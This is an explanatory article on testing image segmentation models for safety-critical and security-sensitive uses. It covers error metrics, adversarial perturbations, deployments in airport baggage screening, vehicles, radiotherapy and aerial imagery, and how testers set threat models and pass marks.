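# Testing image segmentation models before they are trusted in safety-critical and security-sensitive uses

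## What a segmentation model outputs and how its errors are measured

Image segmentation gives every pixel in an image a label, such as road, pedestrian, tumour or knife. An image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, such as "this bag contains a knife". An object detector also draws a rectangle around the knife, but the rectangle includes whatever else is in its corners. A segmentation model traces the knife's outline, and the pixels it assigns to the knife are called the knife's mask. In a 3D scan, such as a hospital CT scan, the model labels small cubes called voxels instead of pixels.

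*A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes several forms of segmentation. Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a class from a fixed list, so two pedestrians who overlap in the image merge into one region. A semantic mask alone is therefore not enough to count people or weapons reliably. Instance segmentation gives each pedestrian a separate mask, and panoptic segmentation combines the two.

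Promptable models mark whatever the user indicates with a point, a box or a phrase, rather than working from a fixed list of classes. The best-known example is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023. One network encodes the image, a second encodes the prompt, and a third combines the two into a mask. A click on a T-shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM outputs three masks and ranks them by confidence.

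SAM and its successor SAM 2 return one object per prompt. SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025) accepts a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every matching object in the image. Meta's *SAM 3.1* keeps this ability and tracks many objects through video faster. Phrase prompts introduce new sources of error. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) points out that results now depend on how well the model connects words with pictures, as well as on where the user clicks. The phrases can also be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues give the examples of "mouse", which may mean an animal or a device, and "mirror", which may or may not include the frame.

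### From image to mask

A semantic segmentation model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class at every pixel of an image. A function called softmax turns each pixel's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then usually gives the pixel the class with the highest probability, a step known as argmax. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) presents a benchmark of street scenes from 50 cities, with images of 2048 by 1024 pixels and 19 classes used for evaluation. A model therefore produces about 40 million scores for each image.

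Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2019) stress in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* that argmax is only one possible decision rule. Their alternative assigns a penalty to each kind of confusion and picks the label with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose a pixel has probability 0.45 for road, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.15 for everything else. Argmax labels it road. If the designers set the penalty at 10 for a missed pedestrian and 1 for any other mistake, the expected penalty is 0.40 × 10 + 0.15 = 4.15 for road and 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 for pedestrian, so the label becomes pedestrian. Because the same network can produce different masks under different decision rules, a test result applies to the network and its decision rule together.

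### Counting errors

Testers score a mask by comparing it with a reference mask, the "ground truth", which people have usually drawn or checked. The reference is imperfect too. Fine annotation and quality control for the Cityscapes dataset took more than an hour and a half per image, yet when different annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of pixels. Agreement rose to 98% when Cordts and colleagues left out pixels that either annotator had marked as unclear.

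For any one class, each pixel falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a pixel that the model correctly assigns to the class, a false positive (FP) is one that it wrongly adds, a false negative (FN) is one that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is one that it correctly leaves out. The common measures are ratios of these counts. The table applies them to an invented image of one million pixels containing one weapon of 2,000 pixels. In the first case, the model marks 2,000 pixels as weapon, 1,600 of them correctly. In the second, it marks none.

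| Measure | Formula | Weapon mostly found | Weapon missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | (TP + TN) / all pixels | 99.92% | 99.80% |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Dice | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Pixel recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Per-object recall | objects found / objects present | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Pixel accuracy barely drops when a model misses the only object that matters, because 998,000 background pixels are still correct. *Object segmentation in the wild with foundation models* (2025), which concerns cameras that help a prosthetic arm grasp things, omits pixel accuracy because its objects are small relative to the frame.

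IoU ignores true negatives, so a large background can't inflate an object's score. It divides the area where the two masks overlap by the total area that they cover together. Dice carries the same information on a different scale (Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)), and Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, warn that reporting both adds nothing. Mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average over all C classes:

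mIoU = (IoU₁ + IoU₂ + … + IoU_C) / C

Per-object recall also depends on what counts as finding an object. Rottmann and colleagues count an object as missed only if the predicted mask of its class doesn't overlap it. This rule is lenient, because one correct pixel is enough for the object to count as found. A common stricter rule requires an IoU of at least 0.5 between the true object and a predicted one.

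Strict matching can mislead in the other direction, by making a model look worse than it is. *SAM3-LoRA* (2026) adapted SAM 3 to find damage in structures and, on one dataset, reached a pixel IoU of 0.86 but an object-level score (average precision at 50% overlap) of only 0.22. Part of the gap came from cracks that the model had marked in two pieces. The scoring counted each of these cracks as one miss and two false alarms. Recall on its own is also misleading, because it rewards a model for marking too much. Before adaptation, the same model had a pixel recall of 0.99 for cracks but an IoU of 0.15. *SAM3-LoRA* attributes this mainly to the thinness of cracks, because an error of a pixel or two at the edge of a thin object has a large effect on IoU. But if both figures pool the same pixels, the model wrongly marked more than five pixels for every correct one, which edge errors may not fully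 explain.

For screening, the most useful measure may be the coarsest one, whether the model can tell if something is present in the image. In *Morphology-Decoupled Segmentation for Multiple Tunnel Defects Under Complex Environments*, Ren (2026) also scores whether each type of defect appears anywhere in the predicted mask of an image that contains it, since a missed type can keep the image from reaching a human inspector. Carion and colleagues also score presence separately from mask quality. On their main benchmark, SAM 3 scored 0.82 on presence, on a scale from −1 to 1, against 0.94 for people. On finding and outlining objects that were present, it scored 65.9 out of 100, against 77.0 for people.

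### What averages hide

IoU repairs the worst fault of pixel accuracy, but mIoU brings an averaging problem of its own. Suppose a 19-class street model has a pedestrian IoU of 0.80. Some fault then makes it erase one pedestrian in fifty, painting road over the whole person. If the erased people are of typical size and the model had been marking them about as well as the rest, 2% of the true positives turn into false negatives. The sum TP + FP + FN stays the same, so pedestrian IoU falls to 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784. Spread over 19 classes, the drop of 0.016 lowers mIoU by 0.016 / 19, or about 0.08 of a percentage point. (The road class also picks up some false positives, but road covers so much of a street scene that they hardly count.)

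Few readers of a results table would notice a change of that size. The finely labelled Cityscapes training and validation images contain about 24,400 people, so missing one in fifty means missing about 488. Per-object recall shows the loss clearly, because it would drop from 100% to 98% for a model that had found everyone.

Assuming that the erased people are of typical size overstates how far IoU would fall. *CorrMem* (2026) notes that many Cityscapes pedestrians are very small and distant, which makes them harder to detect. If the erased people were a tenth of the average size, pedestrian IoU would fall only from 0.80 to 0.798.

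The standard benchmark score pools TP, FP and FN over the whole test set before dividing, so an object counts in proportion to its area. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, found one street photograph in which the front wheel of a car fills about 600,000 pixels, and another from the same dataset in which an entire car fills about 1,000. *Sample-Centric Multi-Task Learning for Detection and Segmentation of Industrial Surface Defects* (2025) calls the result a "pixel dilution effect". Suppose a baggage test set contains one weapon of 40,000 pixels, which the model marks perfectly, and five of 2,000 pixels each, which it misses. The pooled weapon IoU is 40,000 / 50,000 = 0.80, even though the model found only one of the six weapons.

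One remedy, which Cordts and colleagues published alongside IoU, is a second score that gives more weight to the pixels of small objects. Another, used by Wang and colleagues, is to compute IoU separately for each image or object and then average the results. This requires a rule for images in which a class doesn't occur, and the choice of rule can affect the average more than anything else does. *FRED* (2026), a dataset of flooded roads, lists the usual options when neither the ground truth nor the prediction contains the class, which are scoring the image 1 (as *FRED* does), scoring it 0, or leaving it out. If five of 100 bags hold weapons, a model that never marks anything averages 0.95 under *FRED*'s rule, but 0 if the bags without weapons are left out.

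Separate scores for each image also let testers look at the worst cases. Wang and colleagues trained 15 models on each of 12 datasets. On one dataset, PASCAL Context, the models' average IoU per image and class ranged from 46% to 60%. On only the worst 1% of images for each class, every model scored 0%.

Reinke and colleagues show a medical scan on which an algorithm has near-perfect voxel-level recall but misses whole lesions. In another of their examples, Dice gives a higher score to a prediction that finds one of three structures than to a prediction that finds all three. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), the companion work, recommends treating very small structures as an object-detection problem. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares two street images. The one with the higher pixel accuracy (0.86) contained an error that the researchers judged unsafe,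 while the one with the lower accuracy (0.84) did not. The comparison shows that this can happen, but two images are too few to estimate how often.

Per-object recall is also limited, because it treats all objects alike. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a traffic scene in which a detector finds five of nine road users and raises no false alarms, for a recall of 55.5% and a precision of 100%. Neither percentage reflects that one of the missed road users was a cyclist in a safety-critical position. *IDD-AW* (2023) proposes a "Safe mIoU" that penalizes dangerous confusions more heavily. Someone has to decide which confusions are dangerous for each use.

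### Accidents and opponents

The failures described so far could all happen by chance, whereas an adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input, the scene or the training data that makes a model fail. In the most studied version, the attacker changes each pixel value by a small amount, up to a cap set by the tester. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, write the altered image as x′ = x + δ, where no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. The cap ε is called the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel with brightness 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

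A change that small is mostly harmless if it is random, but an attacker can choose it to change the model's output. Suppose that at one pixel the score for "weapon" leads the score for "background" by 0.2, and that this lead is a weighted sum of 1,000 surrounding pixel values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, the budget is about 0.031. If every value changes by that amount in a random direction, the changes largely cancel, and the lead typically shifts by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can choose the directions so that every change reduces the lead. The lead then falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.031 = 0.31, and the model labels the pixel as background. Real networks aren't simple sums, but coordinated changes also affect them much more than random ones do.

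Matyasko and colleagues explain that attacking a segmentation model is in one respect harder than attacking a classifier, because the attacker must change the predicted labels of thousands of pixels at once. This applies when the attacker wants to ruin the whole mask. Someone who wants to hide the weapon in the earlier example needs to change only 2,000 pixels out of a million, and pixel accuracy would still be 99.8% if the attack succeeded.

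Safety and security are usually distinguished by whether harm is accidental or intended. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding intentional attack, though usage varies and some official reports put malicious use under "safety" as well. The paper gives the example of a checksum, a short number computed from a message, which shows whether noise on the line has corrupted the text. A checksum doesn't protect against a person who alters the text and then recomputes the checksum, and neither would more checksums of the same kind. For that, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

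A test-set score estimates how often a model fails on inputs that resemble the test images and arrive in the same proportions. It can mislead even without an opponent. Cordts and colleagues deliberately recorded no heavy rain or snow, so a good Cityscapes score is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a blizzard. An opponent can also change the proportions by choosing inputs the model gets wrong. Suppose a scanner's model misses one weapon in a thousand, always because of the same awkward arrangement of objects. The miss rate is 0.1% for travellers who pack without thinking about the scanner, but a smuggler who has discovered the arrangement and can reproduce it raises it to nearly 100% for their own bags, while the model's average accuracy on the test set stays the same.

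The same flaw can cause both safety and security harms. Lin and colleagues note that an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can make it crash, and that attackers can exploit a predictable flaw even if it arose innocently. For example, a street segmentation model that misses distant pedestrians in low sun is unsafe in ordinary use, and an attacker can exploit the flaw by choosing a time when the sun is low.

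## Where security decisions depend on segmentation

An attacker gains from a wrong mask only if a decision depends on it. Software segments CT scans in both airport baggage screening and radiotherapy. At many airports, a suitcase that raises no alarm goes to the aircraft without anyone looking at its scan, so nobody could notice an object the software missed. In radiotherapy, a clinician normally checks the software's outline of a tumour before the machine delivers any radiation, and could notice if part of the tumour was left out.

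### From X-rays to an alarm

Airport baggage screening has an unusually clear public record of how segmentation leads to a decision. *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (Martz and Crawford, 2009) describes the explosive detection systems that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used on checked bags. About 1,500 of these machines, all based on CT, had gone into service since September 2001. The account is old and omits classified and proprietary details, but it explains the steps more fully than the vendors' current publicity does.

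The scanner sends X-rays through the bag from many angles. The X-ray source and the detectors sit on a ring that turns about twice a second, and the electronics read the detectors about 1,000 times a second, which gives roughly 500 views per turn. Each detector's reading measures how much of the beam the bag absorbed along one line. Software then reconstructs an image from these readings, usually by filtered back-projection. This method sharpens each view and spreads it back across the image in the direction it came from, so dense objects appear where high readings from many views overlap. Each voxel holds an estimate of how strongly the material at that point absorbs X-rays, which is closely related to its density.

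Several physical effects distort the readings. Low-energy X-rays are absorbed more readily than high-energy ones, some X-rays scatter into the wrong detector, and a large, cluttered bag may let very few through. The software only partly corrects for these effects, and the remaining errors make the density estimates less precise.

Next, the software groups voxels into objects. The manufacturers keep many details of their methods private, but Mouton and Breckon (2015), in *Materials-Based 3D Segmentation of Unknown Objects from Dual-Energy Computed Tomography Imagery*, set out a research version in full. It uses scans at two X-ray energies and computes a "dual-energy index" for every voxel:

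DEI = (x_L − x_H) / (x_L + x_H + 2000)

Here x_L and x_H are the voxel's values in the low-energy and high-energy images. A voxel with values of 300 and 200 has an index of 100 / 2,500 = 0.04. The index is a crude guide to atomic number, so it helps separate materials of the same density. The software sorts the voxels into bands by their index and joins touching voxels from the same band into one object. A second model, trained on hand-drawn segments, estimates whether each object is a single item. If it looks like several items stuck together, the software tries to split it.

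Mouton and Breckon called the automatic segmentation of cluttered baggage scans an open problem in 2015. Baggage scanners have to work fast, and their images are noisier and coarser than those from hospital scanners. Many medical methods also rely on prior knowledge of the target, such as a liver, whereas a suitcase can contain almost anything. Five earlier methods came from a programme funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, but their developers had tested them on bags with no threats and little metal, scanned on a medical-grade machine.

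Once the software has separated the objects, it measures them. Martz and Crawford list density, mass and, on scanners with two energies, atomic number. An inaccurate mask can make these measurements wrong. Suppose a bottle of water fills 500,000 voxels of one cubic millimetre each, giving it a mass of about 500 grams. If the mask misses a fifth of those voxels, the software records about 400 grams, even if its density estimate is correct.

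In the last step, the system compares the measurements with those of known explosives. It raises an alarm if the values fall within the range for an explosive and there is enough of the material. CT can't identify a chemical, so harmless items with similar values raise alarms too, and most alarms are false.

A bag that doesn't set off an alarm then goes to the plane. If there is an alarm, an officer looks at the images and may overrule the software. If the officer isn't satisfied, colleagues inspect the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive, and a disposal team deals with anything they can't clear. The system also sends a bag straight to inspection if part of it is too dense for the X-rays to get through.

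Segmentation errors can affect the result by merging objects or splitting them. Martz and Crawford explain that the scanner's limited resolution can fuse neighbouring objects into one, and the measurements of the fused object may not represent any of them. Image errors can also split one object into several pieces, each below the mass limit. Designers can compensate by lowering the limit, but this causes more false alarms. Metal makes both problems worse. Since 2012, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has been working on software that estimates how reliable each pixel is and uses that estimate to help determine whether two neighbouring pixels belong to the same object.

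### How much depends on separating objects

A precise outline may matter less for explosives than this sequence suggests, because an explosive can have any shape. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires explosive detection systems to work regardless of shape, position or orientation. *Automated Threat Recognition For Aviation Security Applications* reports that US guidelines go further and forbid using a threat's shape as a detection criterion. It describes two Livermore designs that classify small neighbourhoods of voxels by material instead.

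Another Livermore team makes the argument directly. Paglieroni, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018), in *ALERT AATR Final Report*, write that software can recognise a threat without extracting any objects, for example by highlighting each region that contains enough voxels of a suspicious material. They did keep a segmentation step in their own system, but a simple one. For each voxel, the software estimates how likely each material of interest is, averages the estimates over the surrounding voxels and picks the most likely material, or "background" if none is likely enough. It joins touching voxels of the same material and makes no attempt to split or merge the results. Each object S then receives a score between 0 and 1:

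score(S) = material fit(S) × physical fit(S)

Material fit is an average over the object's voxels. Physical fit shows whether the object's mass and thickness are in the specified range. An object with a material fit of 0.8, and scores of 1 for an ideal mass and 0.5 for thickness, would have a total score of 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.4. The software would compare that total with a threshold.

This system relies less on separating objects, but it still labels every voxel with a material or as background. In the terms used for street scenes, it does semantic segmentation and very little instance segmentation. An attack that changed the voxel labels could therefore affect it.

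The design was also a prototype. The specification was 90% detection with a 10% false-alarm rate. The team's slides, *LLNL Presentation for ALERT AATR Program Review* (2018), report 82% detection with 24% false alarms on bins containing clay, rubber and salt water. Detection was 95% for clay and 72% for salt water. On four other materials, labelled only m1 to m4, detection ranged from 80% to 94% and false alarms from 1% to 11%, but none met both targets. The researchers had set a single threshold by hand for all images and materials, and they expected thresholds that adapt to each bag to do better.

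The scoring method may account for some of the shortfall. Paglieroni and colleagues complain that the programme's standard measure tested segmentation rather than detection. An object that the software broke up could score badly even if the pieces covered nearly all of it, as with the cracks that SAM 3 marked in two pieces. An officer who only needs to know where to look could use such a result almost as well as an unbroken one.

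Shape matters much more for guns and knives, which are dangerous because of their form as well as their material. Newer products are designed to detect these items. Smiths Detection's page for *APIDS* (automated prohibited items detection system), for example, lists firearms, knives, scissors, axes, grenades, blasting caps, ammunition and blunt objects. The page attributes the detections to "AI-based algorithms", but neither it nor the announcements from Smiths Detection and its competitor SeeTrue specifies whether the software traces an item's outline or draws a box around it.

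That gap limits what outsiders can conclude from published tests. If a researcher erases a knife from the mask of a public segmentation model, the result is only weak evidence about a product that draws boxes. The same machine may still use segmentation elsewhere, because its prohibited-items software works alongside the scanner's own explosives detection. The vendor and the authorities that test the product are best placed to settle the question.

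### Alarm-only viewing

Officers traditionally look at the image of every cabin bag, but under alarm-only viewing they see an image only if the software raises an alarm. If it flags 100 bags out of 1,000, the other 900 go back to their owners without an officer viewing their images. Any weapon in those bags gets through unless another check finds it.

EU rules have allowed software to analyse images from some cabin-baggage scanners in place of a screener since at least April 2023, when a European Commission regulation began to apply. With ordinary X-ray equipment, a screener must view each image. With an explosive detection system, either a screener views the image or prohibited-items software analyses it. Staff must still resolve every alarm from that software. If the scanner's explosives software raises an alarm, the general rule is to screen the bag again by an additional method.

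Martz and Crawford's account of the route taken by a bag without an alarm shows that alarm-only viewing is much older for hold baggage. The Star's *Changi Airport trialling AI to improve security screening for carry-on luggage* (2023) reports that Singapore's Changi Airport eventually wanted officers to check only the cabin bags that software flagged, as they already did with hold baggage. In the trial, the software only highlighted suspicious items for staff.

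A miss has different consequences in the two arrangements. When the software only assists, an officer views every image and can still notice a knife that the software failed to highlight. Under alarm-only viewing, officers see only the images that trigger an alarm, so a missed knife can get through without anyone looking at the image. The software may be identical in both arrangements, so an official approval doesn't show which one an airport uses.

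Approvals have come quickly. Dutch authorities approved Smiths Detection's software in October 2024 (Bielby, 2024). In January 2026, SeeTrue (2026) announced a certificate from the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), a body through which European states evaluate security equipment. It said airports were already using its software for what it calls "Image on Alarm Only", but named none. Smiths Detection (2026) announced its own ECAC certificate in April and presented it as making it possible for officers to skip routine image review.

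Italy followed in July with an approval that covers alarm-only review at all Italian airports, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Smiths Detection wins ENAC certification for APIDS on Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX*. The Italian authority had checked that the software detected items in two other makes of tray as well as it did in the manufacturer's reference tray. Every image includes a tray, so a model trained on scans of one type of tray could behave differently with another.

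### Deployments in 2026

Frankfurt Airport has the largest deployment with a published number of machines. *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, from the airport's operator Fraport, reports that the software runs on more than 50 CT scanners across all terminals. Passenger Terminal Today dates the announcement to 22 January 2026. Fraport says that the software helps staff evaluate images and that staff make the final decision about the items it detects.

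Under that assurance, staff could have the final say over every item the software detects without ever seeing the images in which it detects nothing. Fraport doesn't state whether officers at Frankfurt still view those images. Fraport also calls the deployment a first in Europe, but SeeTrue had claimed two weeks earlier that airports were already using its certified software. Fraport may mean the scale of the operation or its particular form of approval.

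Maastricht Aachen Airport in the Netherlands began using a Smiths Detection system for hold baggage on 1 July 2026, according to Passenger Terminal Today and International Airport Review. Both articles quote the same airport director, so they are probably not independent. The airport says that the system can process more than 1,800 bags an hour, and that it is the first airport in the world to use an "AI-driven" system for hold baggage. For many years, software has selected which hold bags staff look at, so the claim to be first can only concern the newer kind of algorithm.

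The detection layer added at Maastricht can keep learning about new materials, packaging and concealment methods. This could help it keep up with smugglers, but it also means that the model in use next year may differ from the one that passed this year's tests.

In the United States, SeeTrue (2026) said on 7 July that its software had received TSA certification for use with one CT scanner, the Analogic ConneCT. The company said the software was also running at several airports serving World Cup host cities, in lanes for travellers the TSA has vetted in advance. The first installation was at Indianapolis, during the Indianapolis 500 motor race. These are the vendor's own statements. SeeTrue describes software that shows its detections on the operator's screen, and it doesn't claim that US officers have stopped viewing the other images.

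Smugglers and people planning to attack an aircraft have a reason to want these systems to make errors. Because they pack the bag, they can choose what goes into the image and how it is arranged, an advantage that attackers rarely have elsewhere. They usually can't see how the software responded, but an insider at a supplier or an airport might have that information and might also be able to alter the software.

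### Road vehicles and robots

Vehicle software can use segmentation to find the road surface, lane markings, people and other traffic. The masks help determine how the car steers and brakes. If the model labels a pedestrian as road, the car may fail to brake. If it labels a shadow as an obstacle, the car may brake suddenly with a lorry close behind.

Researchers have studied this use closely, as benchmarks such as Cityscapes show, but the benchmarks don't reveal what software runs in cars on sale. Manufacturers have occasionally said more. At a public event in 2022, Tesla's engineers said that customers' cars were running a network that divided the space around the car into voxels and predicted which were occupied. Tesla has revised its software many times since. Other manufacturers may combine boxes, masks, radar and laser measurements, or use a network that turns camera images into a driving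 path without producing a mask that anyone could inspect.

An attacker might want to injure a passenger, stage a collision for the insurance money, stop driverless cars from using their street, or halt a delivery robot to steal from it. All of these attackers can reach the scene, because anyone can stand beside a road or leave an object on it. Most have less to gain than a smuggler, and they risk being seen.

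Human review offers little protection in a fast-moving car. If a driver takes one and a half seconds to notice an error and respond, a car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres before braking begins. In a car without a driver, remote staff may help with a confusing situation after the car has stopped, but they can't check each mask. A second sensor that fails in different circumstances is a more realistic safeguard.

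Slower robots give people more time to correct mistakes. A person wearing a prosthetic arm, for example, can stop the hand if they see it reaching for the wrong object. The cameras for these arms, mentioned earlier, are still a research project.

### Radiotherapy and surgery

Before radiotherapy, staff outline the tumour and the nearby organs on a scan. Planning software uses the outlines to work out a dose that is high in the tumour and low elsewhere. If an outline leaves out part of the tumour, that part may receive too little radiation, and if it leaves out part of the spinal cord, that part may receive a harmful dose.

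Hospitals already use commercial software to draw these outlines. In 2023 NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments and technology, recommended several such products for use while the health service gathers more evidence, on condition that a trained professional reviews the results. Unlike someone who sees only alarms, the clinician has the whole scan on screen and can look for missing tissue, including in places where the software marked nothing. This safeguard works only if the clinician searches carefully, and a plausible outline may discourage that.

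Few people would gain from a wrong outline on a medical scan. Someone might plausibly want one to extort a hospital, harm a particular patient, or perhaps commit fraud over the need for treatment. An outsider can't alter the inside of a patient's body the way a traveller can alter a scene, so they would need access to the hospital's network, the stored scans or the software's supply chain.

Surgeons can plan where to cut or place an implant using a 3D model of a bone segmented from a CT scan, and they can inspect the model before the operation. Researchers have also proposed marking nerves, ducts and other structures in live video so that surgeons can avoid them. Surgeons would have less time to question a mask during an operation, although they would also be looking at the tissue itself.

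### Satellite, aerial and military images

Segmentation models can outline buildings, roads, floodwater, crops and vehicles in images taken from above. Google has used one to map buildings across large parts of Africa and other regions, and planners can use such maps to estimate populations or organise aid. Most people in the areas shown have no reason to deceive the model.

Segmentation masks can lead to tax bills. In 2022 the French tax authority said that software which traces the outlines of buildings and pools in aerial photographs had helped it find more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools. Its staff check the software's findings against tax records before they bill anyone, which protects owners from false detections. But because staff review only what the software marked, as in alarm-only baggage screening, this check doesn't reveal pools that the software missed. Owners can also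 change what the photographs show by covering their pools.

Armed forces have a much stronger motive. They have long hidden equipment from aerial cameras, and now they may also want to mislead the software that sorts the images. A missed missile launcher could leave a commander unprepared, and a false detection could lead to a strike on civilians. Public accounts of Project Maven, the US military programme that applies AI to drone and satellite images, describe software that finds and labels objects. Bounding boxes would be enough for that, so these accounts don't establish that any military decision depends on a segmentation mask. It is harder to judge from outside how thoroughly analysts check the output and whether they look at images in which the software found nothing.

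### Trains and landing aircraft

On a railway, a model can segment the track ahead and mark anything lying on it, to help decide whether to brake. Trains need a long distance to stop, so the software must recognise obstacles while they are still small in the image. Vandals and saboteurs can reach many stretches of open track. Driverless metro lines have generally relied on signalling and on keeping people off the track, so they don't need a camera to find every obstacle. Segmentation can also help inspectors find cracks and leaks in railway and road tunnels. A missed defect there might wait until the next inspection, and people rarely profit from it.

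For aircraft, the equivalent task is to outline the runway and estimate the plane's position from its edges. Airbus completed automatic landings guided by cameras in flight tests in 2020, but those tests don't establish that airlines depend on segmentation. Routine automatic landings commonly follow radio beams, and the pilots can abandon the approach. An attacker would also find it harder to place objects on a guarded runway than beside a public road. The main reason to test runway segmentation is that one wrong position estimate could kill hundreds of people.

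### Faces in footage

Police, broadcasters and researchers may use a segmentation model to hide the faces of witnesses and bystanders before they release a video. Anyone who wants to identify a witness can then search the video for a frame in which the masking failed. They don't need to change the scene or know anything about the model.

A ten-minute video at 30 frames a second has 18,000 frames. Software that hides a witness's face in 99.9% of them leaves it visible in 18, and one clear frame may be enough to identify the witness. A score averaged over frames is therefore nearly useless for judging such software, and testers would do better to count the people whose faces stay hidden throughout the video.

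Automatic face masking is widely used, but much of it doesn't require segmentation. Google Street View has blurred faces and number plates for well over a decade, and a rough box around each face is enough. Outlines matter more in video calls, where services such as Google Meet separate the speaker from the room to blur the background. A mistake at the edge of the speaker can reveal a document or another person, and nobody can check a live call for such mistakes before others see it, as they could with a recording.

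### Comparing the settings

The table ranks these settings by a judgement of how much attention deliberate attacks deserve in each. A setting ranks higher if people with a strong motive can arrange the scene and if nobody looks at what the software left unmarked, and lower if a miss does little damage. Radiotherapy comes last because it gives attackers few opportunities, although accidental errors there can still kill. Cabin baggage would move down several places at an airport where officers view every image.

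| Rank and setting | Evidence of use | Motive to attack | Access to the scene | Human review | Severity of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold baggage | Segmentation documented in older explosives scanners; newer designs undisclosed | High | High: the traveller packs the bag | Only after an alarm | Very high: loss of an aircraft |
| 2. Cabin baggage, alarm-only viewing | Approved, and in use according to a vendor; designs undisclosed | High | High: the traveller packs the bag | Only after an alarm | High: a weapon on board |
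| 3. Military images | Object-finding software in use; role of masks unclear | High | High: forces can hide or disguise their own equipment | Analysts, to an unknown extent | Very high: a missed attack or a wrong strike |
| 4. Road vehicles and mobile robots | Described by one carmaker in 2022; much research | Medium | High on public roads | Usually too late at speed | High: deaths in a collision, with the same flaw in many cars |
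| 5. Face masking | Blurring in wide use, often with boxes; masks used in video calls | Medium, but high for some witnesses | Low, but the attacker can search the released footage | Possible for recordings, not for live calls | High for the person identified |
| 6. Trains and landing aircraft | Research and flight tests | Low to medium | Medium on open track, low on runways | Driver or pilots, where present | Very high: many deaths |
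| 7. Civil satellite and aerial images | In use for maps and tax checks | Medium where money is at stake | High on one's own land | Often only of what the software marked | Usually low: lost tax or a wrong map |
| 8. Radiotherapy and surgical planning | In clinical use | Low | Low: needs access to hospital systems or suppliers | Clinicians can check the whole scan | High for one patient |

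## Setting the threat model and the pass mark

Testers need a written specification before they run any attack. It should include a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and a pass mark, which is the worst result the operator will accept. An instruction to "test it against attack" is too vague, because a cabin-baggage model might withstand a change of 8/255 to every pixel and still miss a knife in an unusual position. The pass mark must be set in advance because a tester who sees the results first can usually find some measure on which the model did well.

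### From the harm back to the mask

In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri trace attacks through a vehicle or robot, from the vision model to the planning software to the steering and brakes. They point out that the planning software acts on the vision model's output with little or no human oversight, so a small error can grow before it reaches the steering and brakes.

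A specification is easier to write if the tester works backwards from the harm, such as a knife on an aircraft, to the decision that would allow it, and then to the mask error that would lead to that decision. Most cases involve one of four mask errors.

| Mask error | Baggage scanner | Road vehicle | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object erased | No alarm for a knife | Car doesn't brake for a pedestrian | A small tumour gets no treatment |
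| Object invented | False alarm, and enough of them stop the lane | Car brakes for nothing | Beam hits healthy tissue |
| Boundary moved | Measured mass falls below the alarm limit | Car passes too close to a cyclist | Edge of the tumour gets too little radiation |
| Label swapped | Software takes an explosive for a harmless material | Software takes a pedestrian for a post and expects no movement | Plan protects the wrong organ |

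Published attacks don't always cover all four. *Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took removing a mask as its basic goal, because SAM's masks carry no labels for an attacker to swap. It then made SAM produce chosen masks, including a hand-designed shape at a random position. These goals correspond to erasing and inventing an object. Many benchmarks report a general fall in IoU, which may not match any attacker's goal. Ruining the outline of a shoe lowers IoU, for example, but doesn't help a smuggler if the knife's mask stays intact.

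The most widely applicable vocabulary for the rest of the threat model comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dated March 2025. It sorts attacks on predictive models by three objectives. An integrity violation makes the model give the output the attacker wants, such as no mask over a knife. An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system, as a flood of false alarms could. A privacy compromise reveals training data or details of the model, which matters here mainly because stolen weights make later attacks easier.

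### What the attacker can reach

The taxonomy treats an attacker's capabilities and knowledge separately. Capabilities include control of the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs, and the ability to send queries. Knowledge ranges from black-box (little or none) through grey-box (partial) to white-box (full). The table lists five kinds of access in rough order of difficulty. An attacker can skip steps. For example, a labelling contractor can alter training data without seeing the weights.

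| Access | In NIST's terms | Where it is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Placing objects in the scene | Control of inputs, black-box | Baggage, public roads, open railway track, one's own land; hardly ever radiotherapy |
| Querying the system | Query access, black-box | Online services and software on open sale; slow and risky at a checkpoint |
| Holding a similar public model | Transfer attack; grey-box if the attacker knows part of the target's design | Every setting, above all where a vendor built on a public model |
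| Holding the deployed weights | White-box | Products that run a public model unchanged, cars in private hands, insiders elsewhere |
| Touching the training data | Control of training data, with or without its labels | Suppliers, labelling contractors, data from the web, systems that keep learning |

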